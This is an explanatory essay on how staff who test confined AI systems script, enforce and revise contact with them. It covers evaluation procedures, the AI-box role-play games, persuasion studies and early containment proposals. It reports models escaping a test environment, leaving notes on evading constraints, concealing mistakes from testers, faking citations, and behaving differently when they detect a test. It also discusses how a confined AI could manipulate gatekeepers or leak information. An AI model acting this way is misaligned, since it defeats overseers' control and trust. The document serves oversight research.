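# Procedures for staff who test AI systems: how contact with a confined model is scripted, enforced and revised

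## Who deals with an AI system under test, and what a written procedure covers

Companies that build AI systems test them before release, and government institutes and outside firms often test them too. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write code. They can also carry out tasks when connected to other software. An evaluation is a planned test of what such a system can do or tends to do. It usually consists of many runs, each of which is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction to the stop. Staff set up the evaluation, read the output and decide when to halt it. Written procedures tell them how to do this, and matter most when a staff mistake could let the system do damage outside the test.

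In October 2024 Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing on a team at the AI company Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of a model from his laptop, each with instructions to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. Within minutes one copy reported success, according to a Mint reporter who watched. People made most of their decisions before or after the run. Cheng's team had spent months asking outside experts which tests to run, and afterwards it would recommend to Anthropic's leaders and board a risk rating that could delay the release.

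### One evaluation from start to finish

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, sets out a sequence for evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026). Evaluators first decide what to measure and choose tests that measure it. They then design a protocol, write the code, run the test and look for faults. The Network left several kinds of test out of scope, including adversarial probing and tests of agents (systems that act on their own with software tools). Things can go wrong most dramatically in those two kinds of test, and without them the sequence includes no alarm, shutdown or restart. Adding those three steps gives about ten points at which a person is involved in an evaluation.

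The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the test, starts by building the sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Anything the operator leaves in the sandbox becomes part of the test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a published test for agents in which the error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the model that it was being tested, and researchers noticed only later.

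The next item is the test brief, the instructions the model gets at the start. They cover its task, its targets, and what it may and may not do. In their own evaluation, Dubois and colleagues gave agents forty hacking puzzles, with ten runs at each. The brief described the work as solving cybersecurity tasks but did not explicitly identify it as an evaluation. Each run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), with no limit on the number of actions or time.

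An approver, ideally a senior person with no stake in getting the results quickly, then has to agree to the start. In October 2026, US agencies recommended that organisations start or resume such work only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US administration's term for AI). The operator starts the run, and the International Network advises trying a few items first to catch faults before the full run.

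The test determines whether anyone talks to the model after that. An interviewer asks it questions, and the wording of those questions is part of the measurement, as the brief is. A red-teamer acts as an attacker and tries to get the system to do something its developer forbids. An AI agent given a long task may receive no further messages from a human.

After a test, staff read transcripts, the records of what the model was told, wrote and did, but they rarely read all of them. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading some in full and only the beginning and end of others, and picking out runs that hit a limit or succeeded suspiciously fast, since a quick success may mean the agent found a shortcut. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, had too many models and tests for staff to read every transcript, so they had other models score transcripts for signs of cheating against a written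 list. Reading transcripts is also a form of contact with the system, because staff act on what they read when they repair the test, run code the model wrote, or tell management that the model is fit for release.

If monitoring software flags something during a run, it alerts an on-call responder, who has to judge the alert and act. Participants in a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Software therefore has to stop the fastest failures before the responder acts. Whatever failed may still be broken afterward, so the US agencies want operators to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting.

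A written procedure also covers whom to tell. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two duties: information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority.

Third-party evaluators, outside firms or institutes that test a developer's model, follow many of the same steps but on someone else's terms. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them. Depending on the work, they may have access to source code, training data, saved versions of unfinished models and discussions with the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi in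 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar it from publishing anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

### Reduced safeguards and long runs

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters on top. A tester who wants to know whether a model *could* help with a cyberattack learns little from a refusal. Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores on their hacking puzzles, and the transcripts showed agents declining key steps, often because they were "too dangerous". The scores therefore reflected reluctance as well as lack of skill. A search for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" caught a few of these refusals but missed others, because different models refuse in different words.

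Developers also test versions with the refusals or filters switched off, here called reduced-safeguard models ("helpful-only" is a common name for one kind). The International Network wants evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice. These models will do more of whatever they are told, by staff or by anyone who steals access, a risk described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. They also have one less layer of protection if they go beyond their task. In July 2026, OpenAI models with their guardrails off left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

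AI systems also now work alone for longer. A chatbot waits after each reply, so the tester can read the answer before deciding whether to send another message. An agent works in a loop, choosing a step, using a tool, looking at the result and choosing again without waiting for a person. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the US guidance of October 2026 is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Staff who test such agents have little chance to redirect them through conversation, so they decide beforehand what the agent can reach, watch for alerts while it works, and read the record afterwards. Staff still interview models, but supervision now takes up much of the job, and a procedure written for conversations does not cover it.

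### What a procedure contains

A standard operating procedure is a written, approved sequence of steps that staff must follow for a recurring task, with named roles and records. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out one of the more complete published examples for AI tests, a planning protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and review. At the end of the project plan phase, before the full test, the team files its plan in a time-stamped repository, and the final report must explain every departure from it. This practice, borrowed from medicine and psychology, makes it harder to hide unwelcome results, as researchers in those fields had been doing.

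The six phases concern honest measurement, and none covers halting a run. A procedure for a test that could do harm needs to cover that too. The table lists the usual parts of a procedure, and its right-hand column gives an invented example for one session at a fictional company.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tests and models the procedure covers | One afternoon session: a pre-release agent with its refusals switched off, twenty server-repair tasks, no interviews |
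| Roles | Who may do what | The operator starts runs. The responder watches alerts and may halt any run without asking. The approver, from another team, signs the start and any restart |
| Preconditions | What must hold before the start | The responder has tried to reach the internet from inside the sandbox and failed. The brief describes the network as the responder found it. The halt command has stopped a dummy run that day |
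| Steps | What staff do, in order | Load version 3 of the brief without edits. Start two runs and read both transcripts in full. If neither shows a fault, start the other eighteen. Send the agent no further messages |
| Stop conditions | Events at which staff or software must halt a run | The agent tries to reach an address outside the sandbox. The monitor gives no signal for one minute. A run reaches four hours |
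| Records | What staff keep | Model version, state of the safeguards, brief, transcripts, and the time of every start and halt with the name of whoever ordered it |
| Deviations | What happens when practice departs from the text | Whoever departs from a step writes down what and why within the hour. Any event that no line here covers counts as a stop condition |

Without the last sentence of the table, a responder who meets something new would have to argue from a document that doesn't cover it, probably while the agent is still working. People will still be tempted to delete the sentence because it guarantees some unnecessary halts.

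### Where procedures fail

These procedures go wrong in three ways: the system does something the procedure does not cover, the system influences the staff, or the staff mislead the system and spoil the measurement.

A brief that forbids hacking can still allow unexpected behavior that doesn't look like an attack. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an unreleased agent that OpenAI asked for the names of lakes above a certain size, with a web citation. The agent had the right lakes but no source to cite, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that.

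Influence on staff is harder to document. Transformer suggests that a capable model could bury inconvenient results or guide researchers towards false leads. To show that the concern is more than theoretical, it cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model in internal use left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's internal constraints. Those notes do not show a model misleading a researcher. Somewhat closer evidence comes from Engadget, which reports that OpenAI found many instances during the training of GPT‑5.6 Sol in which the model added instructions for later versions on how to conceal mistakes from testers.

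Staff can also give the system a false picture. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes a set of 2026 incidents in which the models had been told they were in an offline simulation while the test machines were connected to the internet. Small slips matter too, because models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that a setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

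A model that can spot a test may still behave worse in it than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on a test of whether agents respect warnings with similar moments in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this gap. Runs in which the model worked out that the test was about warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved the results a long way in opposite directions.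 The test cases were only roughly matched to real ones, and the sample of six models was small.

In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to tell Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Its cheating in one environment fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the previous version's fell only from 57% to 53% with the same line. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, though it appears to conflict with it, because the line also gave a clue to the test's purpose. peralice calls the work very tentative. Either way, tidying up a sentence in the brief may change the result, so operators have good reason to load the brief without edits.

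A model may recognise a test and write nothing about it, so staff cannot rule out recognition by searching transcripts for remarks about being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a third-party evaluator that found them frequent enough to make its tests unreliable and declined to issue an assessment of the model.

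## The AI-box experiment: can a person who talks to the system refuse to release it?

In March 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, set up a role-play to find out whether a confined AI could talk a person into releasing it. Yudkowsky played the AI, and Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper, the person who talks to a confined system and has the power to release it. They typed to each other in a private chat channel. Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 if Russell had not released him by the end, but Russell released him.

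The game grew out of an argument about how to handle a future AI far more intelligent than people. Some wanted to keep such a system on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers, until it convinced them that it was safe. Yudkowsky answered that it would talk the programmers into releasing it. Supporters of the plan replied that they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say to change their minds. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he ran the game to show that they were wrong.

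In July Yudkowsky played again, for $20, against David McFadzean, who knew that Russell had given in but couldn't imagine doing so himself. McFadzean also released him. *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the two games, allowed gatekeepers to make up their minds as firmly and as early as they wished.

### The rules

Those two games had only two fixed rules, a two-hour minimum and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set afterwards, and most later players used or adapted it.

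The AI player may say anything inside the fiction, including lies and threats, and need not observe the usual ethical limits on argument. Even a phone call in which the player swears to be honest may be a tactic. Apart from the agreed stake, the AI player may not offer or threaten anything real. The AI player also decides what is true in the fictional world. If the gatekeeper tests a cancer cure supplied by the AI or inspects the AI's code, the AI player decides the result, but the gatekeeper is free to disregard it.

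The gatekeeper must keep talking until the agreed time is up. He may resist by logic, illogic, simple refusal or dropping out of character, but he can't walk away, and he can't arrange to destroy the AI if it argues for its freedom before then. He also can't stall with impossible demands. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player provides one, and it counts as real in the game. If he asks for a week to think, the players skip ahead a week. He alone has the power and the right to release the AI, and he may not consult friends or a committee. If the players disagree about a rule, the gatekeeper decides.

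The AI wins only if the gatekeeper lets it out knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it doesn't count, and neither does a blunder that a real AI could exploit, such as granting it a limited internet connection. The AI player loses when the time runs out, unless the gatekeeper chooses to keep talking. The players announce the game and the stake in advance, and afterwards they reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. In a second message under the same title, Yudkowsky explained that he wanted secrecy because readers of a transcript would say that those particular arguments wouldn't have worked on them.

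These rules would be very odd as instructions for staff. They remove the second signature, the halt command, the colleague to consult and the chance to sleep on a decision, so confinement depends on one person's resolve. They also exclude honest mistakes by the gatekeeper, the most likely failure in a real test. Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a judge to decide whether the AI had got something past the gatekeeper unnoticed, but said he had no time to run anything so complicated.

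### Who got out

Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that after the first two games, people began to offer thousands of dollars for a match. They seemed curious to him rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could sway them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

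Others have played the AI, including Garret, whose *Reflections on being an AI in a box* (2008) describes the game as improvised drama rather than logic. He gave his AI a name, a personality and a long backstory, and tried to appeal to the gatekeeper's emotions. The gatekeeper still refused to release it. Garret came away convinced that a superhuman AI would have no trouble getting released, but a game he lost is weak evidence for that.

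The most detailed reports come from Tuxedage, a member of the LessWrong forum who lost as the AI in January 2013 and tried again later that year. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. He then played the two highest bidders and lost to both. After one more victory, he put his record at three wins and three losses. That matches the games he describes only if it includes his win as gatekeeper, which leaves two wins and three losses as the AI. In a later game, a player called Ra beat the gatekeeper who wrote *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

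| When | AI player | Gatekeeper | What the gatekeeper stood to lose | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yes |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Yes |
| After July 2002, three games | Yudkowsky | Not named | Apparently thousands of dollars | Yes, no, no |
| October 2008 | Garret | Not named | Not stated | No |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Not named | Not stated | No |
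| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not stated | No |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $40 | Yes |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $750 | No |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $750 | No |
| Late 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not stated | Yes |
| Later | Ra | Not named | Not stated | Yes |

The AI player got out in six of these thirteen games. Gatekeepers probably give in less often than this overall, because an AI player who loses has little reason to write up the game. In 2013 Tuxedage knew of only three people, himself included, who had won as the AI, out of a great many games. A reader of his post vaguely recalled an older series by another player in which all but one of the gatekeepers gave in. The table omits that series because the reader called the memory "extremely fallible".

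Gatekeepers seem to have been harder to persuade when they had more money at stake. The AI player won all three games with a known stake of $40 or less, but only one of the five in which the gatekeeper stood to lose hundreds or thousands of dollars. The gatekeeper who lost the one high-stakes game later wrote that he had meant to be indifferent to the money, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win. Eight games are too few to establish that money made the difference. The gatekeepers in the later games had also read about the earlier ones, and Alexei had negotiated a rule change that let him, instead of the AI player, decide what was true in the fictional world.

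### What the games can support

Outsiders can check very little of this. Another forum member read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous gatekeeper who played after him. The only evidence for Yudkowsky's five games is the players' word. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing-game forum, one poster asked why anyone should believe the games had happened. Another, Arenamontanus, answered that he knew some of the people involved and found them sincere, but agreed that somebody ought to do the experiment properly and publish it.

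Fakery seems unlikely, because someone rigging the results would hardly have reported two expensive defeats. But a gatekeeper may have given in for a reason that exists only in the game. Many of the players already worried about AI, and such a gatekeeper might decide that a win for the AI would draw attention to the danger. An employee guarding a real system would have no such motive. Nobody can rule this out while the transcripts stay secret.

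The lack of real consequences could bias the results either way. In *ai box role plays*, a LessWrong discussion, one side argued that a real gatekeeper should be harder to persuade than a role-player because the situation matters. The other side argued that a role-player who wants to win can ignore everything in the story, including a promised cure for cancer, because none of it is real, while a real gatekeeper might open the box if he came to believe that keeping it shut would be worse.

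Defenders of the game reply that it had a narrower purpose, which was to show that a person who claims he could never be persuaded can be wrong. A single genuine release is enough to show this. I think the reply succeeds if at least one of the six releases was genuine, but the conclusion is limited. Yudkowsky himself called the results anecdotal.

The players' forecasts were poor in both directions. Alexei gave the AI a 2% chance of beating him, and the anonymous gatekeeper who played after him gave it less than 1%. Both held out, but both said afterwards that it had been close. Tuxedage had put his chances at 90% against Alexei and 85% against the second gatekeeper, and he lost both games. He made the 90% forecast before he agreed to Alexei's rule change.

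Some defenders go further and say that even a small chance of release is intolerable. Their argument is stronger if the chance recurs. If a gatekeeper has a 1% chance of giving in during each conversation, independent of the others, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But the 1% is an assumption, and the games can't establish the true figure for a human playing the AI, let alone for a machine.

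Accounts of how gatekeepers gave in or held out are more useful to someone writing a procedure. When SoundLogic was asked later whether releasing the AI still seemed right, the answer, after some thought, was no. SoundLogic described a "phase" of wanting to let the AI out rather than a momentary lapse. A real gatekeeper in that state might have recovered if release had required a day's wait. The game can't test this because its rules skip the wait.

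The anonymous gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage credited much of the win to Tuxedage's earlier posts, which had revealed his general approach but not his actual arguments. Tuxedage agreed that he lost because of the hints. This counts against the secrecy rule, because if forewarning helps, organisations that hide successful arguments from their staff are withholding useful training material.

Tuxedage also advises gatekeepers to commit themselves beforehand, steer the conversation, give half-hearted answers to hard questions, drop out of character, and suppress any sympathy. Some of this advice doesn't suit a workplace, because an interviewer whose questions are part of a measurement can't answer half-heartedly or change the subject whenever the model makes a good point.

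Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's comparison with prisons, where inmates presumably argue for their release all the time but very few get out that way. A guard whom an inmate persuades still has to get past other guards and a set of checks. I think this is the best objection to treating the game as settling whether containment works in general, since a person who is persuaded to release the system may still be unable to do it.

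### Persuasion by actual AI systems

In all thirteen games, a person played the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested real language models, though on political opinions and charity rather than release from a box. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

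In the opinion experiments, each participant rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the position again. Software randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader or one of several models, and nobody told participants which. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table gives each human group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the scale, and the AI's lead over that human group.

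| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. Among people who started out opposed to the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. This is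 the result closest to the AI-box experiment, because a gatekeeper also starts out opposed.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and the number of *accurate* claims predicted it less well. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had made things up.

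The fourth experiment used 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Each participant could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a step they had not registered in advance. Among those who replied about their opinions, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on a new donation was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This is less reassuring for containment than for politics, because a gatekeeper's later regret does not undo the release.

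This is much better evidence than the games provide. The researchers also held back most of their transcripts, partly because conversations scored for persuasiveness could help someone train a more persuasive model, but they published 24 examples and the data needed to reproduce their results. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, in text only, so the findings may not carry over to speech or to people who know each other.

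### A stranger's donation and an employee's rule

The 48% is not an estimate of how often a model could persuade a tester to release it. The participants had not promised to resist, changing their minds cost them at most a pound they had just received, and most people already approve of giving to children in need. An employee who releases a system or restarts a halted run breaks a rule he has agreed to and may lose his job. He also knows that he is dealing with an AI, and his employer may have warned him that it could try to influence him. This knowledge may not help him much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

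The opinion experiments also measured a different outcome, the average shift on a scale. Many people can move a few points without any of them doing something forbidden, whereas a gatekeeper either releases the system or doesn't.

Other differences make staff more vulnerable. A participant talked with the AI for a quarter of an hour, but a tester may work with the same model for weeks and read far more of its output than anyone in the study did. Instead of asking to be released, the model could argue that an alert was a false alarm or that a stop condition didn't apply this time, and a tired responder with a deadline might be glad to agree. If the volume of text is what persuades people, limiting the length and speed of a model's replies might help, though the slowed-down models were still about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The coaching result doesn't show whether training would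 help staff resist persuasion, because the debaters were learning to persuade.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that an AI system could sway the people who audit it, but they didn't test it. The box games are closer in form because a person promises to keep a rule, but the players were hobbyists and no real AI was confined. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued publicly that a chatbot he had been testing was sentient, but one case can't show how often testers are swayed. A direct measurement would need trained staff on an ordinary shift, a rule they know, and a model that argues for an exception to it. The researchers would count how many staff gave way, and compare those who could decide alone with those who needed a colleague's approval.

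## The first written rules for researchers, 2010 to 2017

Between 2010 and 2017, a few philosophers and computer scientists wrote rules for researchers who might have to deal with a confined AI more intelligent than themselves. No such system existed, so they relied mainly on argument and the AI-box games. They took the games seriously and assumed that a clever enough system would eventually persuade somebody.

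### Cutting off contact

The strictest proposal came from the philosopher David Chalmers. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of a talk he gave, lists its main points: create the AI in a simulated world, give it no input from outside, leave it no way out, and go slowly. Researchers may watch the system, but it must not be able to tell how they react, because it could learn what influences them and use that to get released.

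Chalmers developed the idea in 2010 and concluded that no seal could be perfect. A system that sends out no information is useless, and any information people observe affects them. People would also control the way out, so a system able to influence them could get out without a technical flaw. Even without talking, a system that had read enough human writing to understand psychology could behave in whatever way would lead its observers to release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well. For staff, this means not talking to the system, not giving it texts about people, and leaving as few signs as possible that anyone designed its world.

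He also sketched what should happen after the period of observation. If researchers disliked what they saw, they could leave the system isolated or slow it down, but he was hesitant about switching it off because it might be conscious. If they liked what they saw, they could first allow limited communication and only later give it physical machines and access to its own code.

Developers of today's language models break the rule on input before testing begins by training the models on huge amounts of human writing. The rule against visible reactions is also hard to follow. A researcher who notices something odd and repeats the test with a changed setup has reacted, and a system that remembers the first run can compare the two. Resetting the system after each run prevents this comparison, but it also prevents researchers from studying what the system learns over several runs.

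### Answers too short to persuade

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) considers a less isolated system, an Oracle, which is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. An Oracle's most dangerous tool is social engineering, which means getting people to act by persuading or deceiving them. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes several ways an Oracle might do this. It could promise an end to poverty or disease, or exploit rivalries among the staff. It could also design a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off. An incorruptible gatekeeper would not protect against the last two, because neither requires anyone to open the box. Armstrong therefore wanted several layers of precaution.

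One of these is to allow only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined". A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, the basic unit of information, and a choice of three at most 1.6 bits. A probability given to three significant figures carries about 10. The AI replies that out-persuaded champion debaters averaged 294 words, or roughly 1,500 bits if each letter of English carries about one. An Oracle restricted to yes and no would need about 1,500 answers to send one such message. The restriction limits researchers equally, since they would need just as many answers to get that much information out of it.

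The limit still has gaps. Armstrong notes that each extra answer gives the system another chance to pass on part of a hidden message, and that a truthful-looking "yes" can steer people towards a bad decision. Researchers also give the system information about the outside world through their questions, and they can't know how much.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, graded levels of communication by how much information they let through. His paper, *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), also proposes "safe questions". Suppose there are two possible routes to a cure for cancer, and trying the wrong one first would delay the cure by three years. Researchers ask the AI which to try first. They have no reason to favour either route and could have picked one without help, and the AI's reply is a single bit. Tossing a coin would delay the cure by a year and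 a half on average, while a malicious AI that always chose wrongly would delay it by three years. Asking the AI therefore risks at most another year and a half of delay compared with tossing a coin.

A panel of experts would check each question before anyone put it to the system. This would guard against an interviewer unknowingly asking a dangerous question, but it would slow the questioning. It would also work only if people had already narrowed the problem to a few options, and that narrowing may be the hardest part.

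Armstrong also suggests checking a random sample of the system's answers. Researchers ask only questions they could eventually solve themselves, then work out the sampled ones in full. They must choose the sample after the system has replied, because it might behave differently if it could tell which answers they would check. If they check 1,000 answers and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all its answers are wrong, since a system with that error rate would pass only 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). But a system that lied once in a million answers would pass 99.9% of the time, and a single lie on the right question might be enough to cause serious harm.

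### Choosing and supervising staff

In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy focused on the software and hardware used to contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. They left developers to decide who may talk to the system, but advised against any two-way conversation once the system exceeds some level of intelligence. They wanted staff to be careful even with logs, since a log can contain text that the system wrote to influence its reader.

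Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2017) wrote in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* that only a few people need to deal directly with the system, so the developer can screen and train them carefully. Screening might catch a spy, or an employee who would release the system because he believed it should be free. Training could reduce the mistakes people make under stress. The drawback is that those few people face all of the system's attempts to trick them.

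Other employees also need some training, because someone who knows nothing about the test might release the system through an action that looks harmless, such as plugging in a cable. The rules of the box games excluded accidents like this, and Babcock and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied how an AI might cause one.

They also wanted developers to keep information from the system, including books on psychology, negotiation and selling, and personal details about the researchers. But an AI has to learn a good deal about people to understand what they value, and much of that knowledge would also help it manipulate them.

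For supervision, they proposed a second set of watchers outside the container, whom the developer would test with varied drills. They also discussed tripwires, which are monitors that shut the system down when they detect something suspicious. Staff may ignore or disable a tripwire that keeps giving false alarms. If one run in a thousand is dangerous, and the tripwire catches every dangerous run but also stops 2% of the harmless ones, staff will see about twenty false alarms for each real one. Drills give them practice at responding to an alarm that matters. The alarm message may also need censoring, because the system could communicate with staff through the details of what it did.

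### Sessions, rotation and a second signature

Banks and armed forces limit what one person can do alone with money or weapons, and a laboratory can borrow their rules. It can limit the number and length of sessions, rotate the staff, require two people to approve a release, and bar anyone who talks to the system from approving one.

A limit on the number of sessions matters because the risk builds up with each one. If each session carried a 5% chance (an invented figure) that the person on duty would wrongly release the system, the chance of at least one release over 20 independent sessions would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Over 10 sessions, it would be about 40%.

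If the risk depends only on the total time spent talking, shortening the sessions doesn't reduce it, because forty half-length sessions are as dangerous as twenty full ones. Shorter sessions help if persuasion takes time to build up, because the break comes before the person gives in. If halving a session cut its risk from 5% to 1.25%, the total risk over forty sessions would be about 40% instead of 64%. With shorter sessions, though, researchers never see behaviour that appears only in long conversations.

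Rotating staff protects against familiarity, because someone who talks to the same system for weeks may grow fond of it, and the system may learn which arguments affect that person. But new people are slower to notice when the system behaves unusually, and rotation exposes more people to the system's arguments. Suppose one employee in a team of twenty would always agree to release the system and the other nineteen never would. The chance of a release is 5% if the laboratory picks one of them at random to do all twenty sessions, but 100% if each employee does one.

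This danger largely disappears if the people who talk to the system can't release it. An interviewer who gives in then has to convince somebody who hasn't spent hours with the system. This arrangement delays decisions and leaves them to someone who knows the system mainly from the interviewer's reports. The interviewer may also repeat the system's argument in good faith, perhaps more convincingly because he is a trusted colleague. Anyone who talks to the system should still be able to halt it alone, because an unnecessary halt usually wastes some time, while a wrongful release may be impossible to undo.

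In theory, requiring two people to approve a release makes a wrongful release much less likely. If each person independently errs in 5% of sessions, both err in only 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05), and the chance of a wrongful release over 20 sessions is about 5%. The rule also takes more staff time and causes the laboratory to refuse more justified requests. If each person independently turns down 10% of justified requests, requiring both approvals raises the share refused to 19%.

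The 5% figure assumes that the two people err independently. The table shows what happens if the second person is more likely to err after the first has erred. The first person still errs in 5% of sessions.

| Chance that the second person errs if the first has | Risk per session | Risk over 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 5% |
| 20% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 40% |
| 100% | 5% | 64% |

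In the last row of this table, the second signature adds no protection. A laboratory can move toward that row when both people read the same transcript, because an argument good enough to convince one will probably have some effect on the other. Shared pressure can have the same effect without any argument from the system, for example when both people face the same deadline or the second reports to the first. Each may also check less carefully because he expects the other to catch any mistake.

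The laboratory can restore some independence by choosing a second approver from another team, who writes down his decision before he hears his colleague's. He can also work from network logs and a checklist instead of the system's words, but he may then refuse more good requests because he knows less about the case.

Armstrong's proposal to question several Oracles separately and compare their answers has the same weakness. A lie succeeds only if every Oracle tells it, which is unlikely if they are very different systems with different aims, but near-copies might well give the same false answer.

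### The authors' own doubts

These writers did not expect confinement to work permanently. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. He hoped for an early period when people could observe weaker systems in reasonable safety. Armstrong called his own review of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise", but insisted that imperfect precautions were still worth having. Babcock and colleagues regarded containment as a way to test systems while developers worked on making them safe enough not to need it.

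Yampolskiy claimed only that his protocol might delay the harm. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he hoped it would give researchers "a little more time". As an example of the leaks they would have to deal with, he said that an AI that controlled its processor's cooling fan could use it to send Morse code. Yampolskiy (2022) went further and argued that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method.

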